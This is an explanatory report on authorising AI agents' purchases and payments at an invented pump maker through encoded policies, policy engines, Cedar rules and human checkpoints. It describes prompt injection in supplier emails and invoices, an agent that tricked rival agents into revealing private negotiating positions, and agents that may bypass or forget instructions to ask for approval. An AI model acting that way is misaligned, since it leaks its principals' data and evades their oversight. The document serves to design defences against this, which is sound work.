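# Authorising high-volume AI operations by encoded policy instead of manual review

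## Authorising AI systems that buy, pay and monitor

Authorisation is the decision to allow a particular action, whether a person or a system makes it. Businesses routinely authorise small actions such as ordering parts, paying bills and dismissing security warnings. Some of these actions are now started by AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

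The familiar safeguard is manual review, in which a person checks each action before it happens. Agents can produce requests faster than people can read them, so companies that use agents have turned to encoded policies, which are written rules on permitted actions that software can apply without a person interpreting them. One such rule might be "Orders under $10,000 from listed suppliers may proceed." People who build, sell and regulate agents disagree about how far these rules can replace manual review.

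### One order, from request to payment

Brackwell Pumps is an invented company that makes water pumps and runs three AI agents. The ordering agent tracks stock and buys parts. The payment agent processes and pays suppliers' invoices. The monitoring agent reviews alerts, which Brackwell's systems raise automatically when something looks unusual, and either closes each one or passes it to a member of staff.

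Suppose shaft seals run low and the ordering agent asks to buy 2,000 of them at $4.10 each, $8,200 in all. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, divides the process from purchase to payment into five steps: purchase authorisation, receipt and acceptance of the goods, receipt of the invoice, approval and authorisation of payment, and the payment itself. At Brackwell, a person or a system must give approval at six points in this process.

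1. Purchase: Brackwell may commit $8,200 to this supplier.
2. Delivery: a warehouse clerk counts 1,900 seals, not 2,000, checks their quality and accepts them.
3. Invoice: the supplier bills for the full 2,000. The department that ordered the seals confirms what arrived, and the bill comes down to $7,790.
4. Payment: a separate official agrees that the money may leave. In US federal agencies this official must check that the law permits the payment, that funds are available, that the goods match the order, that the earlier approvals exist and that the sums are right, and can be personally liable for a mistake.
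5. Alert: the day before the transfer, someone changed the supplier's bank account number in Brackwell's records, and the accounting software raised a warning. The monitoring agent has to close it or pass it on.
6. Transfer: Brackwell's bank accepts the instruction as Brackwell's own.

The alert belongs in this list because closing it, although it moves no money itself, lets $7,790 go to the new account. If a fraudster supplied the account number, closing the alert lets them receive the money.

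Authentication, authorisation and manual review are easy to confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request. When the payment agent presents a valid credential, such as a cryptographic key, Brackwell's systems can identify which agent sent the request. Whether Brackwell owes anyone $7,790 is a matter for authorisation. Manual review is one way of authorising a request, but a company can authorise requests without it.

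A signature on paper showed who had signed, that the signer agreed and (in theory) that the signer had looked. GAO describes electronic signatures as serving the first two purposes, since they identify a particular person as the source of a message and indicate that person's approval of it. An agent's valid credential shows only that the request came from the agent, not that a person approved it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security body, makes the same point about consumer payments in a report quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, which says existing methods were "designed around a human being present to confirm details of the transaction". In the survey behind that report, 85% of 340 financial-services professionals expected agents to make payments on their own, and 65% thought this would require a new authorisation model, according to the Alliance's summary, *Financial Services Industry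 Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026). A company that sells controls for agents commissioned the survey. One candidate for a new model is the mandate, a record, often digitally signed, of what a principal has allowed an agent to do.

### Authorisation by rule before AI

None of this began with agents. Companies have long let rules say yes, and Brackwell's order would have met several of them in 1990.

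A signature limit authorises an employee to spend up to a set sum. A checklist from AGA, a US association of government accountants, requires this authority to be in writing. If Brackwell's buyers may each commit up to $10,000, the order for seals goes through without a manager's approval. Because the limit applies to each order separately, ten orders of $8,200 also go through. Preventing that requires a cumulative limit, which caps the total value or number of actions over a period.

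An approved-supplier list lets an organisation vet its suppliers instead of each transaction. US federal agencies used a version of this called "fast pay", in which they paid invoices first and checked deliveries afterwards. As of 2000, it covered only invoices of up to $25,000 from suppliers that had a good continuing relationship with the agency and had agreed to replace faulty goods. GAO suggested that agencies also add a way to identify first-time vendors and vendors with a history of abuse, and exclude both from fast pay until the agencies were satisfied with them.

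A three-way match checks that the order, delivery record and invoice agree before the company pays. Clerks once did this by comparing the three documents by hand. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*, a help page for business accounting software, describes the match as a setting that an administrator can configure to require approval for any invoice with a discrepancy. Brackwell's invoice for 2,000 seals against a delivery of 1,900 would fail the match and go to a person. This is called escalation, which means sending a request to a person because the rules neither allow nor forbid it.

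Segregation of duties is the rule that no single person or system may both create and approve a transaction. UC Davis' *Internal Control Practices*, guidance for university departments that spend about $550 million a year, recommends that different people approve purchases, receive goods and reconcile the records. A dishonest buyer then needs an accomplice. Brackwell has separate ordering and payment agents for the same reason, though two agents may not be as independent as two employees.

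With enough of these rules in place, every step of a purchase can run without human involvement. An internal audit guide, the University of Toledo's *Purchase Materials and Supplies*, recommends setting the computer to generate purchase orders from material requirements, current stock and preset minimum levels, a process that involves no AI. For payments, GAO described programmed "edits", which are automatic comparisons and calculations that replaced much of the manual examination of invoices.

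GAO wrote that by 2000 the number of transactions, together with scattered offices and pressure to pay promptly, had made it "virtually impossible" for the responsible officers to review every invoice. Oversight had therefore moved from single transactions to the systems that processed them. The officers were still answerable for the payments, but they now needed documented grounds for relying on the system.

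GAO also gave a test for when it is worth checking only a sample. The cost of examining the sample, plus the projected losses from errors on the invoices nobody examined, must come to less than the cost of examining everything. Write *N* for the number of invoices, *n* for the number examined, *c* for the cost of examining one and *l* for the average loss on an unexamined one. The condition is

*nc* + (*N* − *n*)*l* < *Nc*

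which reduces to *l* < *c*. If Brackwell receives 3,000 small invoices a month and a check costs $6, sampling pays as long as the unexamined invoices lose less than $6 each on average. The average is the weak spot. With 300 invoices examined, the other 2,700 can lose $16,200 between them before the saving disappears, and one large fraud could do that alone. A ceiling on value protects against this, and GAO's standard ceiling for sampling was $2,500 per invoice.

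The guide shows what auditors would accept better than it shows how well the rules worked, because GAO reviewed most of the agencies' designs on paper without testing them. In one case where fast pay was already running, an inspector general found that 10% of the invoices paid over five months had incorrect or missing support, with order forms and receiving reports that were wrong or incomplete. Matching three documents is reliable only if the documents are accurate and complete, and any agent that relies on the same records has the same weakness.

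### What an agent changes

Reordering software like Toledo's places an order when stock falls below the minimum, and the same numbers always produce the same order. AI agents have more discretion. They have no agreed definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but they usually plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Told to keep seals in stock, Brackwell's ordering agent might compare quotes, write to a new supplier, split the order in two or propose a different seal. Nobody could have approved these steps one by one, because they were not written down beforehand.

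IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it decides how to act. The two can vary independently, so an agent that follows a strict script but has access to the bank account can do more damage than one that plans freely but can only read the stock database. Encoded policy mainly limits the action-space. Usually, an enforcement point outside the agent holds each request until software called a policy engine checks it against the encoded policy and returns a decision.

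Agents also read text that strangers wrote. A supplier's email, a product page or the notes field of an invoice can contain instructions, and the language model inside the agent may follow them as if they came from its principal. This is called prompt injection. The old reordering program was not exposed to it because it read only numbers. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, describes a study led by MIT Sloan researchers, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the strong performers used prompt injection to trick opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions. Entrants in this competition had every reason to try such tricks, so the study doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary commerce, but it does show that text alone can make an agent reveal private information.

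The speed of AI agents also makes manual review difficult. According to PYMNTS, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators for supplier deals in volumes that no human team could manage. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, which is close to what GAO had concluded about invoices a quarter of a century earlier. Agents can also repeat mistakes quickly. If Brackwell's ordering agent takes "1 box" to mean one seal, it can make the same error across hundreds of parts before anyone opens the first delivery. Other companies may also run agents built on the same model. CIO Dive quotes Sheldon Mills, who led a 2026 review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, as expecting risks to shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system as firms delegate more.

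### How many firms let agents act

In the most recent large survey, the accounting firm EY and the research company Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 senior business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that agents could initiate financial transactions at 21% of the organisations and sign and execute contracts at 19%. The 21% probably includes organisations where an agent initiates a payment but a person still releases the money. Only 6% said they could monitor, detect and recover from problems across most or all of their agents.

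A smaller survey, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), had contrasting results. It covered 60 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, none of which fully allowed autonomous action. Every wholesaler and 90% of retailers restricted agents to looking up information, and the 5% of retailers that let an agent execute anything (perhaps a single company) required human approval. The sample is small and leans towards firms that trade in physical goods, which may explain much of the difference between the surveys.

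Both surveys asked leaders and executives, and are weak evidence about ordinary businesses. Using US Census Bureau data, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that about 18% of US firms used AI of any kind in April 2026, and that sourcing was among the business functions least likely to use it. Agents with authority to spend money therefore seem to be established at a minority of surveyed organisations and rare in the economy as a whole.

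### Four views and five questions

There are four main views about who or what should say yes to Brackwell's agents.

Some hold that a person should approve every action of consequence, because a person can notice what no rule foresaw and can be held accountable for the result. Others would let encoded rules decide, with people writing the rules and handling escalations. A third group would use a model reviewer, a second AI model that judges whether an agent's proposed action should proceed, because it can weigh context that a fixed rule leaves out. A fourth would have suppliers, banks and other counterparties refuse any agent that cannot prove its authority, however reasonable its request. Many companies combine these approaches. The disagreement is over which one should decide when the others are missing or conflict.

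It comes down to five questions.

1. Do people catch the harmful action among hundreds of harmless ones? Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, especially after it has performed well, suggests that Brackwell's reviewer may soon be approving everything.
2. Can rules written in advance capture what the company wants? An order can satisfy every limit and still be for the wrong seals.
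3. Can software close monitoring alerts on its own, when the alert it wrongly closes may be the only sign of a fraud?
4. Can anyone stop a loss before it grows, given that an agent can repeat an error faster than staff can notice it?
5. If no person approved the payment and the money is gone, who answers for it?

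## The case for approval by a person

Suppose Brackwell's engineers decided last week to stop making the pump that uses the shaft seals, and nobody has updated the stock system. The ordering agent sees that stock is low. The supplier is on the approved list and the $8,200 order is under the limit, so every rule allows it. A buyer who had heard about the decision over lunch with the engineers would stop the order.

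The main argument for having a person approve consequential actions is that a rule can test only recorded facts that its author thought to include. Employees know things that aren't recorded in any database, and they can find out more. For example, before releasing $7,790 to a supplier's new bank account, a clerk can call the supplier on the old number to confirm the change.

People can also recognise that a case is new. If a supplier writes that it has been bought by another firm and now wants half the money in advance, there is no delivery record to check the payment against and perhaps no rule about prepayment. AI models have trouble with new cases too. IMDA's guidance includes a case study from X0PA, which sells recruitment agents and keeps human approval for shortlisting and final selection. X0PA trains recruiters to expect its agents to misread unusual career paths and to be less confident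 about candidates with little recorded history. The case study gives no figures for how often recruiters correct the agents, so it is better evidence of where agents fail than of how well people correct those failures.

Finally, an auditor can ask a person why they approved something. IMDA warns that the reasoning an AI model writes out may not accurately explain what it did. A buyer's explanation may be a rationalisation too, but an auditor can question the buyer and compare the answers with what the buyer knew at the time. A buyer who expects those questions also has a reason to look properly before approving. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), the Financial Conduct Authority's review of AI in retail finance, notes that a regulated firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another.

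These arguments assume a reviewer with enough time and information. Mills calls human oversight "not a simple safeguard" because it weakens when reviewers are overloaded, poorly informed or too ready to rely on the model. Much of the case depends on how often reviewers catch bad requests in practice, which is an empirical question.

### How closely a person can be involved

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement.

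1. *Agent proposes, human operates.* A person reviews and approves every action. Brackwell's buyer would approve each email asking for a quote as well as the order itself.
2. *Agent and human collaborate.* The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
3. *Agent operates, human approves.* The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
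4. *Agent operates, human observes.* Nobody approves anything beforehand, though someone may audit the actions later.

Mills uses five roles, named after what the person does. An operator uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise the terms of a savings account. A collaborator plans and acts together with the AI. A consultant gives guidance while the AI leads, as when it plans an account switch and asks for the customer's preferences. An approver signs off key steps, such as a transfer the AI has prepared. An observer monitors an AI that acts continuously within preset limits. Both documents cite the same 2025 paper, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, so their similarity is not independent support for the scheme.

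The roles are useful mainly for showing where risks change. Mills argues that once the person is an approver, safety already depends on how well the firm set permissions and safeguards beforehand. The law firm TLT adds in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* that the UK's accountability rules for senior managers come under strain at both the approver and observer stages, so the difficulty starts while a person is still signing things off. TLT advises firms to specify what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene and how they record a challenge.

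Mills does not expect every task to end up with an observer, and thinks full autonomy is unlikely to suit current UK regulation or public attitudes.

### Where to put the checkpoints

IMDA advises organisations to require approval at "significant checkpoints". These include high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that could create legal liability, and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. IMDA also suggests checkpoints for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for limits that users set themselves.

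The advice on payments is ambiguous. If every payment is irreversible and every irreversible action needs approval, someone at Brackwell must approve all 3,000 small invoices a month, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. Under IMDA's third level, however, only payments above a set amount need approval. The guidance is voluntary and its checkpoints are examples, so Brackwell would have to decide which reading to follow.

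IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, without pages of logs. For high-risk actions, the reviewer can be required to write a justification before approving or rejecting. If the reviewer is unreachable, or the agent attempts a new type of action that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse by default. In a case study on the open-source agent platform OpenClaw, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a prompt instruction to ask first.

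IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are still paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that they are approving everything, and very quick approvals may point to fatigue or automation bias.

Neither number is conclusive. If one request in 200 is bad, a perfect reviewer overrides 0.5% of requests, but a careless reviewer who rejects a few at random might have the same override rate. Brackwell would need to know which requests were bad to tell the two reviewers apart.

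### What EU law requires

In the EU, the two legal provisions that come closest to requiring human approval of AI systems' actions do not require it for a company's routine purchases.

The first is Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and disregard its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

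Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can intervene. It specifically requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

These requirements are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national enforcement arrangements.

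*Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists stand-alone high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. The listed uses include judging a person's creditworthiness and monitoring employees' performance, but not ordinary purchasing or invoice payment.

The second provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. That intervention can come after the decision,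 so the law does not always require a person to approve it beforehand.

Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped that change. Negotiations were still under way in spring 2026.

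Adding a human reviewer has different effects under the GDPR and the AI Act. Under the GDPR, a reviewer with real influence over the outcome takes the decision outside Article 22, because it is no longer solely automated. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and a company cannot escape that classification just by adding a person, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefits. The system is high-risk even though a case handler investigates each flagged application, because the flag itself can delay payment. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act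 authoritatively.

### Which of Brackwell's tasks the law covers

Suppose Brackwell operates in the EU. Its ordering and payment agents deal mostly with companies, while Article 22 protects individuals. The Commission's draft guidelines also exclude systems that assess only companies from the high-risk categories that concern individuals.

Most of the monitoring agent's work is outside the high-risk list too. Under the draft guidelines, the staff-monitoring category excludes systems used purely to protect property and company assets, the credit category excludes fraud detection, and the critical infrastructure category excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity. A bank's monitoring for money laundering is also outside the credit category unless the bank uses the same system to judge creditworthiness.

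The table applies these rules to six tasks. The answers for individuals depend on details and are less certain.

| Task | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Order seals from a company | Outside | Outside |
| Pay a company's invoice | Outside | Outside |
| Close an alert about a company's new bank details | Outside | Outside |
| Block a self-employed contractor's payment on suspicion of fraud | Probably outside | May apply if the effect on the contractor is serious and no person takes part |
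| Judge a self-employed customer's creditworthiness from personal finances | Probably covered | May apply if no person takes part |
| Score employees on their performance | Covered | May apply if the score alone settles something like pay |

A small change of use can make a system high-risk. IMDA suggests using data analytics to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. If Brackwell used an AI system to do this, that system could be high-risk because it would be monitoring staff. Splitting a task between agents does not avoid the rules, because the Commission's draft treats linked agents as one system when together they serve a high-risk purpose.

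These two provisions leave Brackwell to choose who approves the order, the invoice and the bank-details alert. Other laws and its own contracts may still limit that choice.

### Every action or selected ones

Few people who favour human approval want it for every action. IMDA considers continuous oversight impractical at scale and warns that demanding it can cause automation bias and alert fatigue. Mills expects retail finance to adopt risk tiers, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger controls for tasks that are high-value or matter to a customer's outcome.

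A simple calculation shows why stakes and reversibility matter. Let *p* be the chance that a requested action is wrong, *r* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, *L* the loss that Brackwell could not recover afterwards, and *c* the cost of the review. Considering money alone, approval beforehand is worthwhile when

*prL* > *c*

If a review costs $6, 2% of requests are wrong, and reviewers catch half of those, then reviewing an unrecoverable $7,790 payment to a new bank account prevents an average loss of $77.90. Reviewing an order of seals that Brackwell can return at a cost of $150 prevents an average loss of $1.50, which is less than the review costs.

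Reviewing everything could also make the important reviews worse. If the extra requests tired reviewers so much that they caught only 5% of errors, the check on the bank account would save just $7.79. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out the value of having a person accountable for the decision. The formula also works badly for new kinds of action, because nobody knows *p* for them.

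Dayos, an automation company featured in IMDA's guidance, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. It scored each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates.

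The weak point is that the agent itself sorts the requests, judging how urgent and complex each one is. Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, though both can change what someone can see or do. An agent that mistook a permission modification for an access request could grant access without any engineer seeing the request.

Selective approval also turns some human decisions into rules. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, an engineer's approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can be permanent for a project. The same command then runs without human review unless the monitoring software flags it as suspicious. Brackwell would do much the same if a manager, after approving 50 orders for seals, told the system to stop requesting approval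 for orders under $10,000.

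## The case for approval by encoded rules

A manager who tells the system to stop asking about orders under $10,000 has made a rule, perhaps without thinking of it as one. Supporters of encoded policy want companies to make such rules deliberately and let software apply them to every request, while staff deal with the exceptions.

Encoding a rule lets staff argue about it before the company spends any money under it. If Brackwell's purchasing, finance and audit teams all read "orders under $10,000 from listed suppliers may proceed", somebody can point out that the rule has no cumulative limit. When clerks approve orders one at a time, the company's real policy is whatever each clerk does, and two clerks can apply different standards for years without knowing it.

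A company can also test a rule before relying on it. Brackwell could run a draft policy over last year's orders to see which ones it would have stopped. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends in *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* that companies log the rules' decisions on live requests for a period, without blocking any, before enforcing them. For later changes, *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) suggests rerunning a fixed set of cases and listing every request that the revised policy would newly allow, refuse or send to a person.

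Some rule languages allow rules to be analysed as well as tested. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced Amazon's Cedar language, describes an analysis that can confirm that a rewritten set of rules grants exactly the same permissions as the old one. No such check can confirm that a team of clerks will make the same decisions after their training manual changes.

Once a rule is in force, it produces the same decision from the same facts, whether the request is the first of the day or the three-thousandth. An auditor can run a payment from last March through the rules in force at the time and get the original decision. This consistency also means that a mistaken rule repeats its mistake on every request it covers.

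Automatic checks are also cheap. By the formula *prL* > *c*, a $6 review was not worth making on an order where it prevented an average loss of $1.50. Once Brackwell has paid someone to write and maintain the rules, each automatic check costs a tiny fraction of $6, so checking such an order becomes worthwhile. The chance *r* of catching an error also does not fall as the number of requests grows. But *r* is zero for an error that no rule covers, such as ordering seals for a discontinued pump.

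### From request to decision

Rules need software around them to have any effect. A request from Brackwell's payment agent to send $7,790 to the seal supplier goes through four steps.

1. *The enforcement point holds the request.* This is usually a gateway between the agent and the company's tools. The gateway has the credentials for the bank and the agent does not, so the agent cannot pay by another route.
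2. *Trusted systems supply the facts.* The gateway fetches the order, the delivery record and the date on which the supplier's bank details last changed.
3. *The policy engine evaluates the rules.* It compares the request and the facts with the encoded policy and returns a decision.
4. *The enforcement point acts on the decision.* It passes the payment to the bank, refuses it and gives the agent a reason, or holds it for a person. It also records what happened.

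Other software sends the policy engine structured data and enforces the decision that comes back, so the engine itself moves no money. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* describes this separation for a widely used open-source engine. Brackwell could therefore keep one set of rules for its purchasing, accounting and warehouse systems.

The facts should come from trusted systems because the agent may be wrong about them. A supplier's email might persuade it that the supplier is on the approved list. The agent might also never see the relevant fact, since an invoice doesn't show that someone changed the account number yesterday. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes tests in which agents received ordinary business data without the details that determined whether an action was permitted. Wu and Gong reviewed 600 runs by five models and found that agents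 could take actions that looked valid and had the user's approval but broke the organisation's policy. Better reasoning cannot reliably fix this because the agent lacks the necessary information.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions under which software can guarantee that agents obey a policy. Every relevant action must pass through the enforcement point, and the facts given to the policy engine must be accurate. Both conditions are harder to meet than they sound, because an agent with a web browser and a company card can buy things without going through the purchasing system, and the records behind an invoice can be wrong, as the fast-pay inspection found.

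Designers also have to decide what happens when the check breaks. The specification in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) refuses the action if the policy is missing or the authorisation service is down. The experiment in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) did the opposite and let an action through if the check crashed, so that bugs in the code would not block legitimate work. That is reasonable in a simulation, but at Brackwell anyone who could crash the check could get paid.

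### Refusal by default

A Cedar request has four parts: who is asking, what they want to do, what they want to do it to, and the circumstances. Cedar calls the requester the principal, which here means the agent, not the company it works for. Each rule either permits or forbids the requests that match it. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine combines the rules as follows.

1. If any matching rule forbids the request, the answer is Deny.
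2. Otherwise, if any matching rule permits it, the answer is Allow.
3. If no rule matches, the answer is Deny.

The third line is refusal by default. If Brackwell never thought to write a rule about gift cards, its agents cannot buy any. Under the opposite default, Brackwell would have to list every harmful purchase in advance, and any it missed could be used for fraud. However, refusal by default also blocks legitimate requests until someone writes a rule for them.

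The first line gives prohibitions priority over any permission, so people can understand each prohibition without reading the rest of the policy. Suppose Brackwell forbids payments to recently changed bank accounts. A year later, someone in another department adds a rule permitting immediate payment of urgent invoices. The bank-details rule still applies, even though that person may never have seen it.

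In the payment protocol in *AESP* (2026), by contrast, an agent can have several policies, each granting a specific ability, and an action goes ahead if any one of them permits it. This suits a user who wants to add a separate allowance for each supplier. It also means the most permissive matching policy decides, so one careless addition can override all the stricter ones. The protocol tries to prevent this by requiring a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

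Cedar reaches the same decision regardless of the order in which it evaluates its rules. AWS used automated reasoning to prove this, and also to prove that Cedar denies any request that no rule permits and that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule permitting it. The proofs cover how Cedar combines rules, but they cannot show that Brackwell chose sensible ones.

### A purchasing policy in code

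Suppose Brackwell has a small repair workshop in Leeds, which buys in pounds and has tighter limits than head office. The workshop wants to allow orders of up to £500 from approved suppliers within budget, send larger orders to the manager, and block payments to any supplier whose bank details changed in the last 14 days. In Cedar, the policy could look like this. The resource is the supplier, totals are rounded up to the nearest pound, and "&&" means "and".

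```
// Rule 1: small orders go ahead
permit (
    principal == Agent::"ordering",
    action == Action::"placeOrder",
    resource
)
when {
    resource.approvedSupplier &&
    context.total <= 500 &&
    context.total <= context.budgetLeft
};

// Rule 2: larger orders may go to the manager
permit (
    principal == Agent::"ordering",
    action == Action::"askManager",
    resource
)
when {
    resource.approvedSupplier &&
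    context.total > 500
};

// Rule 3: pay invoices that pass the three-way match
permit (
    principal == Agent::"payment",
    action == Action::"payInvoice",
    resource
)
when { context.threeWayMatch };

// Rule 4: never pay into recently changed bank details
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"payInvoice",
    resource
)
when { resource.daysSinceBankChange <= 14 };
```

Cedar can return only Allow or Deny, so the policy defines asking the manager as a separate action. When Cedar denies an order, it also returns the rules that determined the decision, and the gateway uses these to check whether a prohibition caused the denial. If none did, the gateway submits a second request to check whether the agent may ask the manager.

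| Request | Facts | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 100 seals for £410 | Approved supplier, £2,000 left in budget | Rule 1 | Goes ahead |
| Order 400 seals for £1,640 | Approved supplier, £2,000 left in budget | None at first, then rule 2 | Waits for the manager |
| Pay the £410 invoice | Documents match, bank details changed three days ago | Rules 3 and 4 | Stops |
| Order 50 seals for £190 | Supplier not on the approved list | None, either time | Stops |

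If the manager agrees to the £1,640 order, the gateway can resubmit it in the manager's name, under a separate rule for what managers may buy. The policy would also need a cumulative limit, since the agent could split that order into four of £410.

The third request shows why the prohibition must take precedence. The order, delivery record and invoice all agree, so rule 3 alone would allow payment to whatever account is on file. Rule 4 blocks the payment without anyone having to judge whether the change of account was fraudulent. An honest supplier that has switched banks will have to wait or persuade a member of staff to intervene.

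This policy also has a subtle flaw in how it handles missing data. If the supplier database fails to return the number of days since the bank details changed, Cedar cannot evaluate rule 4. According to Cedar's security guidance, the engine ignores any rule that produces an error. Rule 3 still matches, so the payment goes through. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour so that one faulty rule among a hundred would not make an application refuse every request.

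Brackwell could fix the flaw by adding "more than 14 days since the last change" as a condition of rule 3. A missing number would then disable both rules, and the payment would fail by default. Alternatively, the gateway could refuse any payment for which Cedar reports an error. This would also cover faults in other prohibitions, but would risk the stoppages that Cedar's designers wanted to avoid.

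### Adding a third answer

Other systems include escalation among the policy engine's possible results. *VeriWeave Govern*, by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, describes an engine that can return "deny", "review" or "allow". It denies any request that matches a prohibition. It sends any other request to a person if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. It allows the rest. The order from the unlisted supplier, which the Leeds policy refuses, would go to a person under this system.

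If a rule requires an approved change record, no number of weaker documents can replace it. VeriWeave uses a small statistical model to score whether a document is current, properly signed and from an authoritative source, but the score only determines whether the document counts. Fixed rules decide what happens to the request. Companies can also keep Cedar or Open Policy Agent for the basic rules and put VeriWeave's checks around them. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) similarly leaves Cedar's decision method unchanged and proposes a wider layer that includes human approval.

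Some designs have more possible answers. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) specifies five: allow, deny, alter the request, pause for a person's approval, and defer because the context is insufficient or contradictory. Specifying an answer is easier than building the process behind it. Uchibeke's specification, for example, includes escalation, but the accompanying software had not implemented it as of March 2026. AWS recommends that companies use human review for financial transactions and other actions that change things, and that they plan for reviewers who do not respond in time.

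Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested VeriWeave on 60,000 artificial cases. It answered 98.9% of them correctly and never allowed an action that it should have stopped or escalated, partly because the correct answers came from the same ideas about evidence and review that the system was built to enforce. The tests with a safeguard removed are more informative. The system wrongly allowed 21% of all cases without the rule that prohibitions take priority, 13% without the rule that unknown actions go to a person, and 29% without the evidence check.

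In a second test, two people independently judged 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. They agreed on every case and would have allowed 80 of them. Given equivalent policies, VeriWeave, Cedar and Open Policy Agent each sent 30 of those 80 to a person unnecessarily, but none wrongly allowed anything. The researchers had originally marked the same 30 cases for review, so the excess caution came from the people who wrote the policy. If Brackwell's rules escalated harmless invoices at the same rate, a person would have to review 1,125 out of every 3,000, which would take 37.5 hours at two minutes each.

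### Permission for a single payment

The rules so far decide whether an action may happen. AGENTCAP (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also limits how the agent can use an approval. When its policy engine approves a request, it issues a capability token, a digitally signed permission for one kind of action. The agent presents the token with its request, and a gateway checks the token before the tool runs.

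The researchers give a bank transfer as an example. Their policy attaches these conditions to it.

| Field | Setting | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Action and resource | Write to bank transfers | The token works for nothing else |
| Intent | Pay a bill or send a payment | The agent must declare one of these purposes |
| Trust | At least 0.8 | The agent's recent record must be good enough |
| Requires | Get balance | The agent must already hold valid permission to read the balance |
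| Lifetime | 30 seconds | The token then expires |
| Budget | 1 | The agent can use the token once |
| Deny groups | Financial write | The policy can stop the agent from also holding permissions that would be dangerous in combination |
| Bound parameter | Recipient | The recipient must appear in a trusted source |

Each token expires quickly and works only once, which limits what a thief could do with a stolen one. The declared purpose is weaker protection, because the agent supplies it and a manipulated agent can claim to be paying a bill. The declaration mainly stops an agent from obtaining permission for one purpose and using it for another.

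The condition on the recipient is aimed at prompt injection. AGENTCAP records where values came from and refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as an email. If the user's own instructions also name that recipient, the payment can proceed. This would stop a fraudster who emailed Brackwell's agent a new account number, but not one who had already changed the number in Brackwell's supplier records, if the policy treated those records as trusted. The 14-day rule is still useful for that case. The example also has no condition on the amount, so a manipulated agent could overpay a genuine supplier.

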